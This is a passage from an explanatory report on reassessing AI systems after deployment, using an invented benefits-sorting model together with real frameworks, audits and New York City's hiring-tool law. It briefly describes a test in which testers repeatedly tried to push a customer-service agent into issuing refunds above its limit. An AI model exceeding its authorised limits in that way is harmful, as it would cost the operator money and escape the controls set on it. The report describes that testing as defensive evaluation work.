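Missing group data are harder to notice, because they usually leave a blank in a table without triggering an alarm. DWP compares groups only if at least 70% of people have answered the relevant equality question. Too few of the people the model referred had answered, so age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could measure. The 70% rule is sensible, but missing answers can still distort the results. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 applicants in group B identify themselves and have an error rate of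 10%, while the other 300 have a rate of 20%. The true rate is 13%, but the agency will measure 10%. Legal limits on collecting or keeping sensitive data can also leave group data missing. The agency should track how many people it can't assign to a group and look for signs that the model treats them differently.

When errors are visible only after some decisions, an agency can check a random sample of the others. DWP sends employees a mix of requests that the model rated high-risk and low-risk, and doesn't tell the employees the rating or that the model made the referral. This also makes them less likely to simply agree with the model. The sample has to be fairly large. In the invented agency's fast queue, only 20 of group B's 740 applications contain missed mistakes, so a random sample of 100 would include two or three of them. The checks can delay payments to honest people, though an agency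 could avoid that by checking after payment.

Complaints are quicker to collect, but their number can fall while the risk rises. Rao and colleagues report that people may not complain if doing so is burdensome or if they don't know they can. If 5% of wrongly sorted applicants in group A complained, but only 1% in group B, the agency would receive about 46 complaints a quarter at launch. Six quarters later, after group B's errors had nearly doubled and group A's had fallen slightly, it would receive about 42. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough for monitoring generative AI in healthcare.

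### Using one language model to grade another

If the invented agency used a language model to summarise applicants' letters, many summaries could be acceptable, and staff couldn't read them all. Organisations often use a second language model to judge such outputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that judges pass some bad answers and fail some good ones, yet most evaluation systems either treat their verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections.

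These mistakes can distort a trend as well as a single score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses an illustrative judge that fails 10% of good answers and passes 30% of bad ones. If the true share of good answers is θ, the judge will pass

$$p = 0.9\,\theta + 0.3\,(1-\theta).$$

A fall in good answers from 90% to 80% would then appear as a fall from 84% to 78%, which is six points instead of ten. If the agency knows the judge's error rates, it can correct for them by calculating θ = (p − 0.3) ÷ 0.6. It can estimate those rates by having people grade a sample of the same answers, though the corrected figure then needs a wider margin of error.

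The correction fails if the judge is more accurate for one version of the system than for another. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example that assumes a judge passes 90% of good answers from the old version but only 87% from the new one, and rejects 95% of bad answers from both. The true share of good answers rises from 63% to 65%, but the judge's pass rate falls by a quarter of a point. The opposite mistake would be worse for monitoring. By the same arithmetic, a judge that passed 93% of the new version's good answers would turn a two-point decline into an apparent gain of about 0.2 points. People therefore need to recheck the judge whenever the system changes.

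Judges can also miss errors because they lack the right information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a test in which a judge was given only an answer and found nothing wrong in any of three runs. The error could be found only by comparing the answer with a source passage that the judge hadn't received. In the benefits case, a judge would need the applicant's letter as well as the summary to detect that the summary left out her change of address.

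Even with the letter, a judge may miss the same things as the model it grades. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that this is a particular danger when both models come from the same family. It also reports that judges are unreliable at detecting false statements in summaries of clinical documents, and that their verdicts vary with the wording of their instructions and the language of the text. If many people in group B write in another language, the judge could be least reliable for the group that most needs monitoring.

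Polished writing is another problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet on the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeals body. The best answers looked like authentic legal documents and could sometimes seem professional to non-experts, but a language model's grades differed substantially from the human examiners' grades. Newer models may grade better, but an agency can't assume they will do so on its own letters.

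The invented agency could have the judge check all the summaries first, then have officials grade a random sample of those it passed and those it failed, separately for each group. It should also keep a fixed set of old letters and summaries that officials have already graded, and run the judge on them every month. If the judge's verdicts on this set change, the supplier may have updated the judge, and a change in that month's scores may not reflect a change in the summaries.

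## Revising the risk judgement and acting on it

Officials learn from an alarm that a figure has moved, but not why it moved or what to do about it. Suppose the invented agency's chart raises an alarm in August, when officials measure group B's error rate at 12.6%. They then have to find out whether the model has really become worse and decide whether the agency should keep using it. A scheduled review involves the same work, usually with less urgency.

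### Confirming the change and finding its cause

Officials can start by checking a fresh random sample of group B's applications. Alarms tend to follow unusually high measurements, which may be partly due to chance, and that chance error won't carry over to a new sample. A second official should also judge some of the files without seeing the first verdict, in case the measured rate rose only because staff became stricter. The agency should set a deadline of perhaps two weeks, since checking can easily become a way to put off a decision.

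To find the cause, the agency can run the launch version of the model on August's applications. If the launch version gets 10% of them wrong and the current version 13%, retraining has probably caused the decline, and going back to the launch version would undo it. If both get 13% wrong, the applicants or the rules have changed, and the launch version would be no better. The agency can run this test only if it kept the launch version. Lu and colleagues recommend recording which data, code, settings and model make up each release, though they note that this adds to development costs.

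The right fix depends on the cause. If the agency retrained the model on too few cases from group B, adding more may help. If officials recorded that group's outcomes wrongly, adding more of those records could make the model worse. If the agency issued a badly translated form, it needs to replace the form but doesn't need to change the model.

A model can become less accurate because a public service has improved. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for UK civil servants, gives an example from children's social care. Researchers have found that a parent's own time in foster care predicts abuse or neglect of the child, but the link may exist partly because foster care used to serve people badly. If reforms improve foster care, a model trained on old records will overestimate the risk in these families and could undermine the reforms.

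### Revising likelihood and severity

A confirmed change in the error rate is only one part of the risk. For harms that begin with a technical failure, Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, divides the expected loss into three factors:

$$E[L_F \mid A] = P(F \mid A)\; P(H \mid F, A)\; E[S \mid H, F, A].$$

A is the system as the organisation has set it up, including its data, permissions and safeguards. F is a failure, H is harm that gets past the safeguards, and S is the severity of that harm. L_F is the resulting loss.

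In the invented case, a failure means sending an honest applicant to the slower queue, and severity is the number of weeks she waits. Appeals take eight weeks, too long to shorten a six-week delay, so at launch no safeguard prevents the harm. The table is based on the assumption that the model's error rate is the same for honest applicants as for others in group B.

| Situation | Chance of a wrong delay | Chance that safeguards fail to prevent it | Weeks of delay | Expected weeks per honest applicant |
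|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 10% | 100% | 6 | 0.60 |
| More errors | 13% | 100% | 6 | 0.78 |
| More errors and a staff shortage | 13% | 100% | 10 | 1.30 |
| More errors and a quick second check | 13% | 50% | 6 | 0.39 |

The staff shortage matters more here than the errors that triggered the review, so reviewers should re-estimate all three factors, whichever one prompts a review. The last row assumes that an official checks each delayed application within a day or two and clears half of the honest applicants. Honest applicants would then wait less on average than at launch, even though the model is still worse than it was then.

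An average can hide severe harm to one person, such as an applicant who is evicted during her six-week wait. Srivastava therefore requires a separate stress scenario for severe or irreversible harms, and does not convert losses of dignity or autonomy into money to add them to other losses. The procedure also covers harm from a system that works as intended, such as a justified delay that the agency never explains. Reviewers need to assess each such harm separately.

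### Testing the safeguards again

The quick second check would deserve credit only if officials had measured what it catches. Srivastava distinguishes four kinds of safeguard: those that merely exist, those whose design someone has reviewed, those with measured results, and those whose results an independent party has verified. For severe or irreversible harms, an organisation can't rely on a safeguard without measured results, and should normally have those results independently verified too.

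The agency could test its officials by adding wrongly sorted files to their normal workload. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 10% of such files, it would need at least 29 test files, and the officials would have to catch every one. The test must also establish whether they have the time and authority to move an application, because officials are a safeguard only if they can correct the mistakes they spot.

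Two safeguards may also fail together. If one fails 10% of the time and the other 20%, and their failures are independent, both will fail 2% of the time. Without evidence of independence, the figure could be as high as 10%. The invented agency would have this problem if the officials who made the second check also heard the appeals, since they might make the same mistake twice.

### Reducing the risk

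CSIRO's continuous assessment method lists three ways to reduce a risk: make the harm less frequent, make its consequences smaller, or respond to it better. The invented agency could correct the training data so that fewer honest applicants are delayed, pay a temporary allowance to those who are waiting, or settle appeals within a week. The list is useful because a technical team will tend to think of retraining first, although an allowance might protect people sooner.

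CSIRO also recommends "extension points", places where an organisation can adapt the assessment to its own setting. For example, an agency whose applicants speak many languages might add questions about translated letters. The method doesn't specify how to choose these additions or when a risk has become low enough.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) offers developers of the most capable AI models a more exact way to decide how much protection is enough. A developer sets a risk tolerance, which is a level of risk it must not exceed, and then pairs two kinds of measurement. Key risk indicators measure the danger, for example through a model's score on a hacking test, and key control indicators measure how well the safeguards work. If a risk indicator crosses its threshold, the matching control indicator must reach its own threshold. If it can't,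 the developer must pause development.

The developer sets the tolerance and the risk threshold, which together determine the control threshold. For example, the hypothetical agency could adopt the launch figure of 0.6 expected weeks per honest applicant as its tolerance and keep the delay at six weeks.

| Group B's error rate | Share of wrong delays that safeguards must prevent |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
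| 13% | 23% |
| 16% | 38% |
| 19% | 47% |

This lets the agency know in advance how good its second check has to be. But it also allows the model to keep getting worse for group B as long as the safeguards improve enough to compensate, so the agency would still need a limit on the error rate itself.

The tolerance is also an ethical choice, which the formula can't determine. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set it through a democratic process, as the US aviation regulator does when it limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. Without such a rule, developers set a tolerance implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and outsiders can't easily tell what it is.

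### Deciding whether to keep using the system

The agency now has five main options, which it can combine.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The risk is still within the agreed limit | The fresh sample shows a 10% error rate |
| Restrict | A tested safeguard can block the harm | Officials approve every delay for group B |
| Repair | The cause is known and the agency can test a remedy | The agency returns to the launch version |
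| Suspend | Serious harm is likely and no safeguard works | A faulty update misdirects thousands of people |
| Retire | Repairs have failed, or the benefits no longer justify the risk | Several retrainings leave group B at 13% |

Srivastava uses a similar list but adds escalation, which passes the decision to someone with more authority. Under that procedure, a restriction must prevent the harm from reaching people. Using the benefits model on only 5% of applications would wrong fewer people, but it would not protect the applicants the model still sorted.

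Suspending an AI system can itself cause harm. The launch version sends 7,200 honest applicants to the fast queue each quarter. If the agency switched the model off and officials took ten weeks to sort each application by hand, all of these applicants would wait to prevent a few dozen extra errors about group B. Returning to an earlier version would be much better if it still worked. Lu and colleagues recommend a switch that lets people turn off an AI component at once, and gradual releases that make it easier to go back to an older version. They acknowledge that running several versions is complex and expensive.

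One example of a retired system is Smart Check, a model Amsterdam developed to select welfare applications for investigation. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's account, the city revised the model after tests revealed bias. In a pilot with real applicants, some biases remained, including against women, and the city abandoned the system. The city had stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that it would decide after the pilot whether the new approach was better for residents.

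This is good evidence that a repair made before launch can fail on real applicants, and that a public body can act on such a result. It is weaker evidence about systems in long use. A city can end a pilot fairly easily, but an agency that has relied on a model for years may no longer have the staff to do the work without it.

### Who decides and what they record

The team that built the system shouldn't be the only judge of whether to continue. Campos and colleagues assign each risk to a senior manager and have a separate chief risk officer advise and challenge that manager. The board oversees both, and auditors check independently whether the process works. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assign similar responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight,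 ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power.

In the invented agency, the head of the benefits programme could own the risk, an ethics officer from another branch could lead the reassessment, and the head of the agency could approve any decision to continue. The duty manager should be able to restore the last approved version immediately, without asking anyone. Putting the newer version back into service should require approval, because by then there is time to look at the evidence.

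Companies' published policies are often vague on these points. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 AI companies' policies against 65 criteria based on Campos and colleagues' framework. Ten companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to proceed, but the policies often didn't make clear who had the final say or could veto a decision. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. No company scored above 50% for its commitment to halt development if safeguards fell short. OpenAI, for instance, promised to halt development at critical levels of capability but didn't address withdrawing a model already in use.

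These scores are based on what companies had written by late 2025, which may differ from what they do. The researchers also worked at SaferAI, which produced the framework they used for scoring.

Campos and colleagues suggest keeping a continuously updated register that records each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, its indicators and a plan of action. Leslie and colleagues add the date, the outsiders consulted and the date of the next reassessment. They also ask how the organisation will redress any harm, which is easy to forget once the model works again. The invented agency should contact the applicants it wrongly delayed and compensate them where it can.

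A public note after each review should include the decision, the reasons for it and any restrictions. Independent investigators may need much more information about a disputed system. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that Amsterdam released several versions of Smart Check, and data on how the system had evaluated real applicants, after journalists made a public records request.

### How long a decision lasts

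A decision to continue can go out of date just as the original assessment did. Srivastava proposes a cycle of evaluation, authorisation, monitoring, challenge and reassessment, in which every authorisation names the person who gave it and has an expiry date. "Challenge" means deliberately testing whether the safeguards and monitors still work. An authorisation can't outlast the evidence behind it, and by default it lasts at most 90 days for the highest-priority risks and a year for the lowest.

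A change to the system can end that evidence's validity sooner. For each piece of evidence, the organisation records which components it depends on and how strongly. The effect of a change then follows from this table:

| How strongly the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To some extent | No effect | Review | Retest |
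| Only slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing authorisation only until a set deadline. It can't support new decisions until someone repeats the test.

If the hypothetical agency treated each quarterly retraining as a major change, it would have to measure group B's errors again every quarter, because the old figures would no longer be valid. It would need only a quick review of its interview findings on whether applicants understand their letters, because those findings hardly depend on the model. The agency could therefore repeat the tests that retraining affects without redoing the whole assessment.

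The method works only if the organisation knows what its evidence depends on. If the agency forgot to list a supplier's model that summarises applicants' letters, an update to that model might not prompt a new test. The rules also don't add up small patches, and Srivastava leaves each organisation to set its own limit for them.

### What happened when people tried these procedures

No published trial of any of the three procedures follows a real system from an alarm to a revised decision and then checks the result. The study closest to a trial of CSIRO's approach used a related set of questions. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) reports that assessors interviewed the leaders of eight research projects at an Australian national research organisation in early 2023 and held a second round a few months later. They rated the likelihood and impact of risks on a three-by-three grid.

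The questions uncovered some risks that the teams had missed. One leader of a drug-discovery project hadn't considered how agreements with universities affected the ownership of chemical formulas stored there. Accountability was the main concern, while human-centred values appeared relatively low-risk. Participants thought there were sometimes too many questions. The trial supports using the questions to find risks. But because the projects were at an early stage and the second round explored known risks in more depth, it doesn't show whether reassessment catches changes in a system already in use.

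Srivastava demonstrates R-BED only on an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. None of 25 attempts to force a refund above the limit succeeded, but the agent's true failure rate could still have been as high as 13.7%, above the 10% allowed, so the result remained unresolved. After an independent check was added, none of another 60 attempts succeeded, which lowered the upper bound to 6%.

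Even then, the rules allowed only a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests, because nobody had evidence from realistic use that unauthorised refunds never went through. The example shows that the rules can produce a definite and fairly cautious answer, but not that they prevent harm. Srivastava states that nobody has validated the method.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tested parts of the frontier framework on more realistic material by building nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They linked scores on two hacking benchmarks to estimates of the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they cause. Nine experts made estimates for one scenario, and the team also used language models to simulate experts. Seven of the nine cyberattack models indicated that the AI systems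 of the time increased the risk. The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and the team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures yet.

The control indicators are even less developed. Stelling and colleagues found that no company scored above 10% for measurable safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. Without such figures, a company can detect that a model has become more dangerous but can't show that its safeguards are strong enough.

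### The cost of reassessing late

The invented benefits model shows how much timing could matter. If nobody intervenes, group B's error rate rises by 1.5 points at each retraining, causing 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 extra errors over six quarters, or 315 in total. If a review after four quarters restores the 10% rate at once, the total is 150. Detecting the rise after two quarters and repairing it just as quickly limits the total to 45.

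These figures assume that the rate is constant within each quarter, that the agency knows it exactly and that the repair lasts. They include errors from the first retraining onward, three months after launch. If the agency raises its alarm in August and completes the repair by the end of September, it can limit the extra errors to 45. If late answers delay the alarm until November and the repair until the end of December, there will be 90.

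The next table shows what happens over the same six quarters if the repair is late or imperfect.

| Result of the repair | Detection after two quarters | Review after four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Restores 10% at once | 45 | 150 |
| One quarter late, with retraining paused | 75 | 210 |
| One quarter late, with retraining continuing | 90 | 225 |
| Removes only half of the increase | 105 | 210 |
| Restores 10% for one quarter, then the rise resumes | 135 | 165 |
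| Has no effect, and the rise continues | 315 | 315 |

Errors about group B rose while errors about group A fell, so the total across all applicants did not increase. Returning to the launch version would make the two error rates equal again, but it would not reduce the total, and some people in group A would be worse off. A better repair would lower group B's error rate and keep group A's improvement.

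Early detection also achieves little if the agency leaves the cause in place. An agency that acts after two quarters but lets errors start rising again makes 135 extra errors, only 15 fewer than one that waits four quarters and fixes the problem permanently. In the seventh quarter, the first agency would make another 60 extra errors and the second would make none.

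## What an assessment before deployment can do that later ones cannot

An assessment before launch can prevent some harms altogether, while monitoring can limit a harm only after someone has suffered it. In the invented example of the benefits model, even the fastest repair came after 45 extra errors about group B. An assessment before launch is therefore worth doing even if its description of the system soon goes out of date.

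### The case for assessing first

A project is easiest to cancel before anyone relies on it. After two years with the model, the hypothetical agency might have moved the officials who used to sort applications to other work and signed a long contract with a supplier. If a reviewer then concluded that the agency should never have used the model, it would have to rebuild a whole service to act on that conclusion. If the reviewer concluded this before launch, the agency would lose only the money it had already spent.

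An assessment before deployment can prevent some harms that can't be undone. If a model causes a six-week delay that leads to a family's eviction, correcting the model months later won't give them back their home.

Early assessment also protects the first users. Suppose the model's first version puts 19% of group B's applications in the wrong queue, although the agency expected 10%. If the agency relies on monitoring and needs a quarter to find and fix the problem, the model will make 90 extra errors. If officials first try the model on 1,000 old applications from group B, they will almost certainly notice the problem, and no applicant will be affected. Benefit applicants haven't volunteered for an experiment, so the agency should use live cases to learn only what it can't learn any other way.

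A launch decision is also dated and signed, which identifies who has to explain it, though it doesn't guarantee that they thought carefully. Under continuous assessment, several managers might each approve a version slightly worse than the last, until the error rate reached 19% without anyone having decided that 19% was acceptable.

The last advantage is that the agency can still observe how decisions are made without the model. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues point out that assessors often have to compare a project with what would happen if it didn't go ahead. Before launch, the agency can record how long officials take to sort applications by hand and how often they make mistakes about each group. Once the model has replaced them, the agency can only estimate how applicants would have fared without it.

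### Collingridge's dilemma

The main objection to early assessment is that people know too little to do it well. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, set out the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it fairly easily, but they can't foresee its harmful effects well enough to know what to change. He gave the example of an early British commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time a technology's harmful effects are obvious, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

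The second half of the dilemma applies to software too. An agency can restore an old version of a model within minutes, but that doesn't undo the staffing changes, contracts and new uses that have developed around the model.

The first half of the dilemma is also only partly true of the benefits model. The agency can work out without operating data that a six-week delay will hurt someone who has no savings, and that an appeal taking eight weeks can't shorten it. It would need operating data to discover that group B's error rate rises by 1.5 points at each retraining. Early assessors should therefore concentrate on the system's purpose and its worst consequences, and treat the error rates they estimate as provisional.

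Collingridge favoured decisions that people could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong, and didn't think better forecasts would solve the problem. Reversibility is therefore one of the most important things to examine before launch, because it determines how much later assessments can achieve.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

Metcalf and colleagues distinguish harms, which people experience, from impacts, which assessors measure as proxies for harms. For example, environmental assessors measure pollutants in a river, but the harm is that people who drink from it get sick. If assessors choose a poor proxy before launch, it can mislead later reviewers too.

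An assessment made after deployment can miss serious harm and come too late to prevent it. In 2018, Facebook hired a consulting firm to assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar, after critics accused the company of playing a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The firm listed impacts such as failing to remove accounts that spread hate speech. Metcalf and colleagues object that its report never mentioned the refugee crisis. Partly because of the assessment, Facebook removed accounts linked to Myanmar's military, but too late to protect the people who had fled.

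They also argue that an assessment doesn't make an organisation accountable unless someone can use it to demand changes. Under US environmental law, government agencies can require private developers to alter their projects. A company that assesses its own effects on human rights usually decides for itself which findings to act on, and over time it may come to define what counts as compliance.

In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst (2021) argues that a system's developers alone have much of the information an assessment needs, so they will inevitably have some discretion, and regulators will need their cooperation. He suggests that regulators learn how firms work and identify "pause points" in development, when firms can hand over information.

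In the invented agency, one such point would be when the team chooses what the model should predict. An assessor could ask why the model looks for mistakes in applications rather than for people in urgent need. By launch, changing what it predicts might mean building a different system. The assessor would need the team's cooperation to learn about the choice in time, and enough authority to make the team reconsider it.

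### The cost of assessing repeatedly

The best evidence on the workload comes from a large audio-streaming platform. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) analysed 107 assessments that the platform's teams had completed for recommendation, personalisation and subscription systems, and interviewed eight employees, including engineers and product leaders. The assessment form had more than two dozen questions, and trained representatives helped the teams complete it.

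Teams often lacked the time and engineers to run the recommended tests. Many didn't have suitable measures of harm, baselines for comparison or thresholds for action. Other product work also left them little time for problems they had identified themselves. Some had inherited old systems after reorganisations and didn't fully understand them, which is a good reason to write the first assessment while the people who built the system are still there.

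The assessments led to improvements in recommendations and search, better data for tracking the platform's effects, and less use of unnecessary data. But this was one company's internal programme, and Ashar and colleagues studied how employees experienced it and did not measure how much harm it prevented.

Some of the testing now takes less human work because language models can write and mark tests, as they did for *HumanAgencyBench*. But people still have to decide which results are unacceptable and repair the system.

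An agency can also limit the work by repeating only part of the assessment. Suppose a full assessment of the invented model takes six people four weeks, or 840 hours. Repeating it after every retraining would take 3,360 hours a year. The agency could instead repeat it once a year and check all of group B's applications each quarter. Officials already check the slower queue, so they would only need to examine the 740 applications in the fast queue. At 20 minutes each, that adds about 990 hours a year, for a total of roughly 1,830. This is still more than twice the hours needed for a single assessment, which would be hard to justify for a low-risk system.

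Staff may also start to ignore alarms if most of them are false. Running 20 tests each month at the 5% level would produce about 12 false alarms a year. If one real problem a year also set off an alarm, officials would find nothing wrong in about 12 of 13 investigations. Twenty CUSUM charts with the settings used earlier would give about two false alarms a year, though they would usually take longer to detect a rise to 13%.

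### New York City's yearly audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful test of whether a legal duty to repeat an assessment works. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for differences by sex and race, and to publish a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. Under a common US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, but the city's law doesn't require any particular result.

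For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to job seekers. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool plays a large enough part in decisions, and employers judge that for themselves. Two companies could use the same software and only one of them would need an audit. The researchers call it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell whether an employer has broken the law or has no duty under it.

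In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. Most of the audits reported ratios consistent with the rule of thumb, but missing data on race and sex could often have hidden a violation. Employers and auditors also tended to replace an old audit with the new one at the same web address, so readers could not compare them to see whether a tool had become fairer.

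New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, but the state auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

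The department also didn't routinely check whether companies had renewed their audits, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full, including monitoring the yearly deadline, but refused to look for violations that no one had complained about.

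WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a focus on algorithmic decisions. These changes remove part of its excuse, but to enforce the law better it would still have to find the employers that are required to have an audit.

New York's experience is strong evidence that a yearly deadline achieves little if nobody keeps a list of the systems it covers. It is weaker evidence against continuous assessment, because the city required only a narrow yearly statistic and barely enforced that requirement. Canada's published record has a similar gap, since it doesn't show which departments have reviewed their assessments. A public register of every covered tool and all its dated audits would help in both places.

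Repeating an audit doesn't help much if the audit measures the wrong thing. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by one supplier's software. Averages across all the positions hid the bias, so a yearly audit that combined the positions could miss it every time. Examining each position separately, the researchers found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for at least one job where the software's results for their group broke the four-fifths rule.

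### Relying on the operator's data

Employers also have a reason to avoid finding out whether their systems discriminate. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more. Publishing a bad result could help someone sue the employer. Regulators can weaken this incentive by making the penalty for not measuring higher than the likely cost of disclosing a problem and fixing it promptly.

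Even a willing organisation may lack the necessary records. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examines about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022 at Barcelona's public employment agency, which uses a supplier's platform to find candidates for employers. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, so anyone relying on a 2017 assessment in 2022 would have greatly overestimated the gap.

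The supplier withheld its matching method, and 24% of the records didn't include the candidate's gender. The agency also had no record of which candidates the platform left out of its search results or which keywords staff used. A later auditor can't recover information that nobody saved. Galdón-Clavell works for an auditing firm, which has an interest in more audits, but these gaps would be a problem for any auditor.

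The best time for an organisation to set terms with a supplier is before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another one. Early assessors can require the supplier to provide records of each version, access for independent testers and notice of updates. They can also make sure the organisation saves the information later reviewers will need.

### The temptation to launch early

If managers know that monitoring will follow, they may launch a system with problems they would otherwise have fixed. They get the savings immediately, while the errors harm applicants until someone detects them. The streaming platform's teams struggled to make time even for problems they had already found, which makes this more worrying.

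The invented agency could reduce the temptation by setting standards that the system must meet before launch even if monitoring is planned, such as a maximum error rate for each group. It could also refuse to launch until it had paid for the monitoring staff, measured the baseline and tested its ability to return to manual sorting, because monitoring is much more likely to happen if it is ready on the first day. The official who signed the launch decision should have to present the results of the first review.

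### Releasing a system in stages

Staged release combines early and continuous assessment by exposing more people to a system only as evidence about it improves. The agency makes a new decision before each expansion. The stages for the invented model might look like this:

| Stage | Applications affected each quarter | What the agency can learn | Decision at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on old applications | 0 | Each group's error rate on past cases | Whether to try the model on new cases |
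| Shadow running | 0 | Each group's error rate on current cases | Whether to let it affect anyone |
| Pilot | 500 | How officials and applicants respond | Whether to expand, repair or stop |
| Half of all applications | 5,000 | Whether the slower queue and appeals can cope | Whether to use it for everyone |
| All applications | 10,000 | Slower and less common effects | Whether to renew approval |

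In shadow running, the model ranks new applications while officials sort them by hand without seeing its rankings. The agency can then compare the model's choices with the right answers for all 1,000 of group B's applications, which gives it about a 91% chance of detecting an error rate of 13%. A 5% pilot would include only about 50 applications from group B and would have only about a 20% chance of detecting the same error rate. The agency could improve that chance by including more of group B in the pilot, but this would put more of the group at risk.

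The pilot can reveal problems that shadow running can't, because the rankings start to affect people. Officials may trust the rankings too readily, applicants may give up, and payslips may go out of date in the slower queue. Before the pilot, the agency should write down which results would stop the expansion. It should also require a new signature before the model moves to the next stage, so that the model stays where it is if evidence is missing. A full assessment still has to come before the pilot, because the pilot affects real people.

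Going slowly can also hurt honest applicants, because if the model works well, each extra quarter of shadow running makes them wait longer for an answer. The agency should therefore set an end date for each stage and collect only the evidence it needs for the next decision.

Staged release works badly for rare harms. If one application in 10,000 leads to a disaster, the chance of seeing at least one among n applications is

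$$1 - 0.9999^n.$$

A pilot of 500 applications has about a 5% chance of including even one case. The agency would need roughly 30,000 applications, or three quarters of full use, to raise that chance to 95%. A pilot with no cases is therefore almost no evidence that such a harm won't happen.

An assessment before deployment can also miss harms that appear only at scale. A pilot at one employer can't show what happens to a job seeker when hundreds of employers screen her with the same software and it rejects her each time.

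Irreversible harms are the hardest case, because even a small pilot can cause them. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't get the copies back if the first users find a dangerous ability. Assessors therefore have to work out beforehand how such a harm could happen and whether a safeguard would stop it, and they must be able to refuse even the first stage if they can't find a safeguard that would. Sometimes they can make the harm reversible instead. The invented agency could pay a temporary allowance to everyone in the slower queue from the first day of the pilot, so that a wrong ranking would be more likely to cost the agency some money than to make an applicant lose her home.
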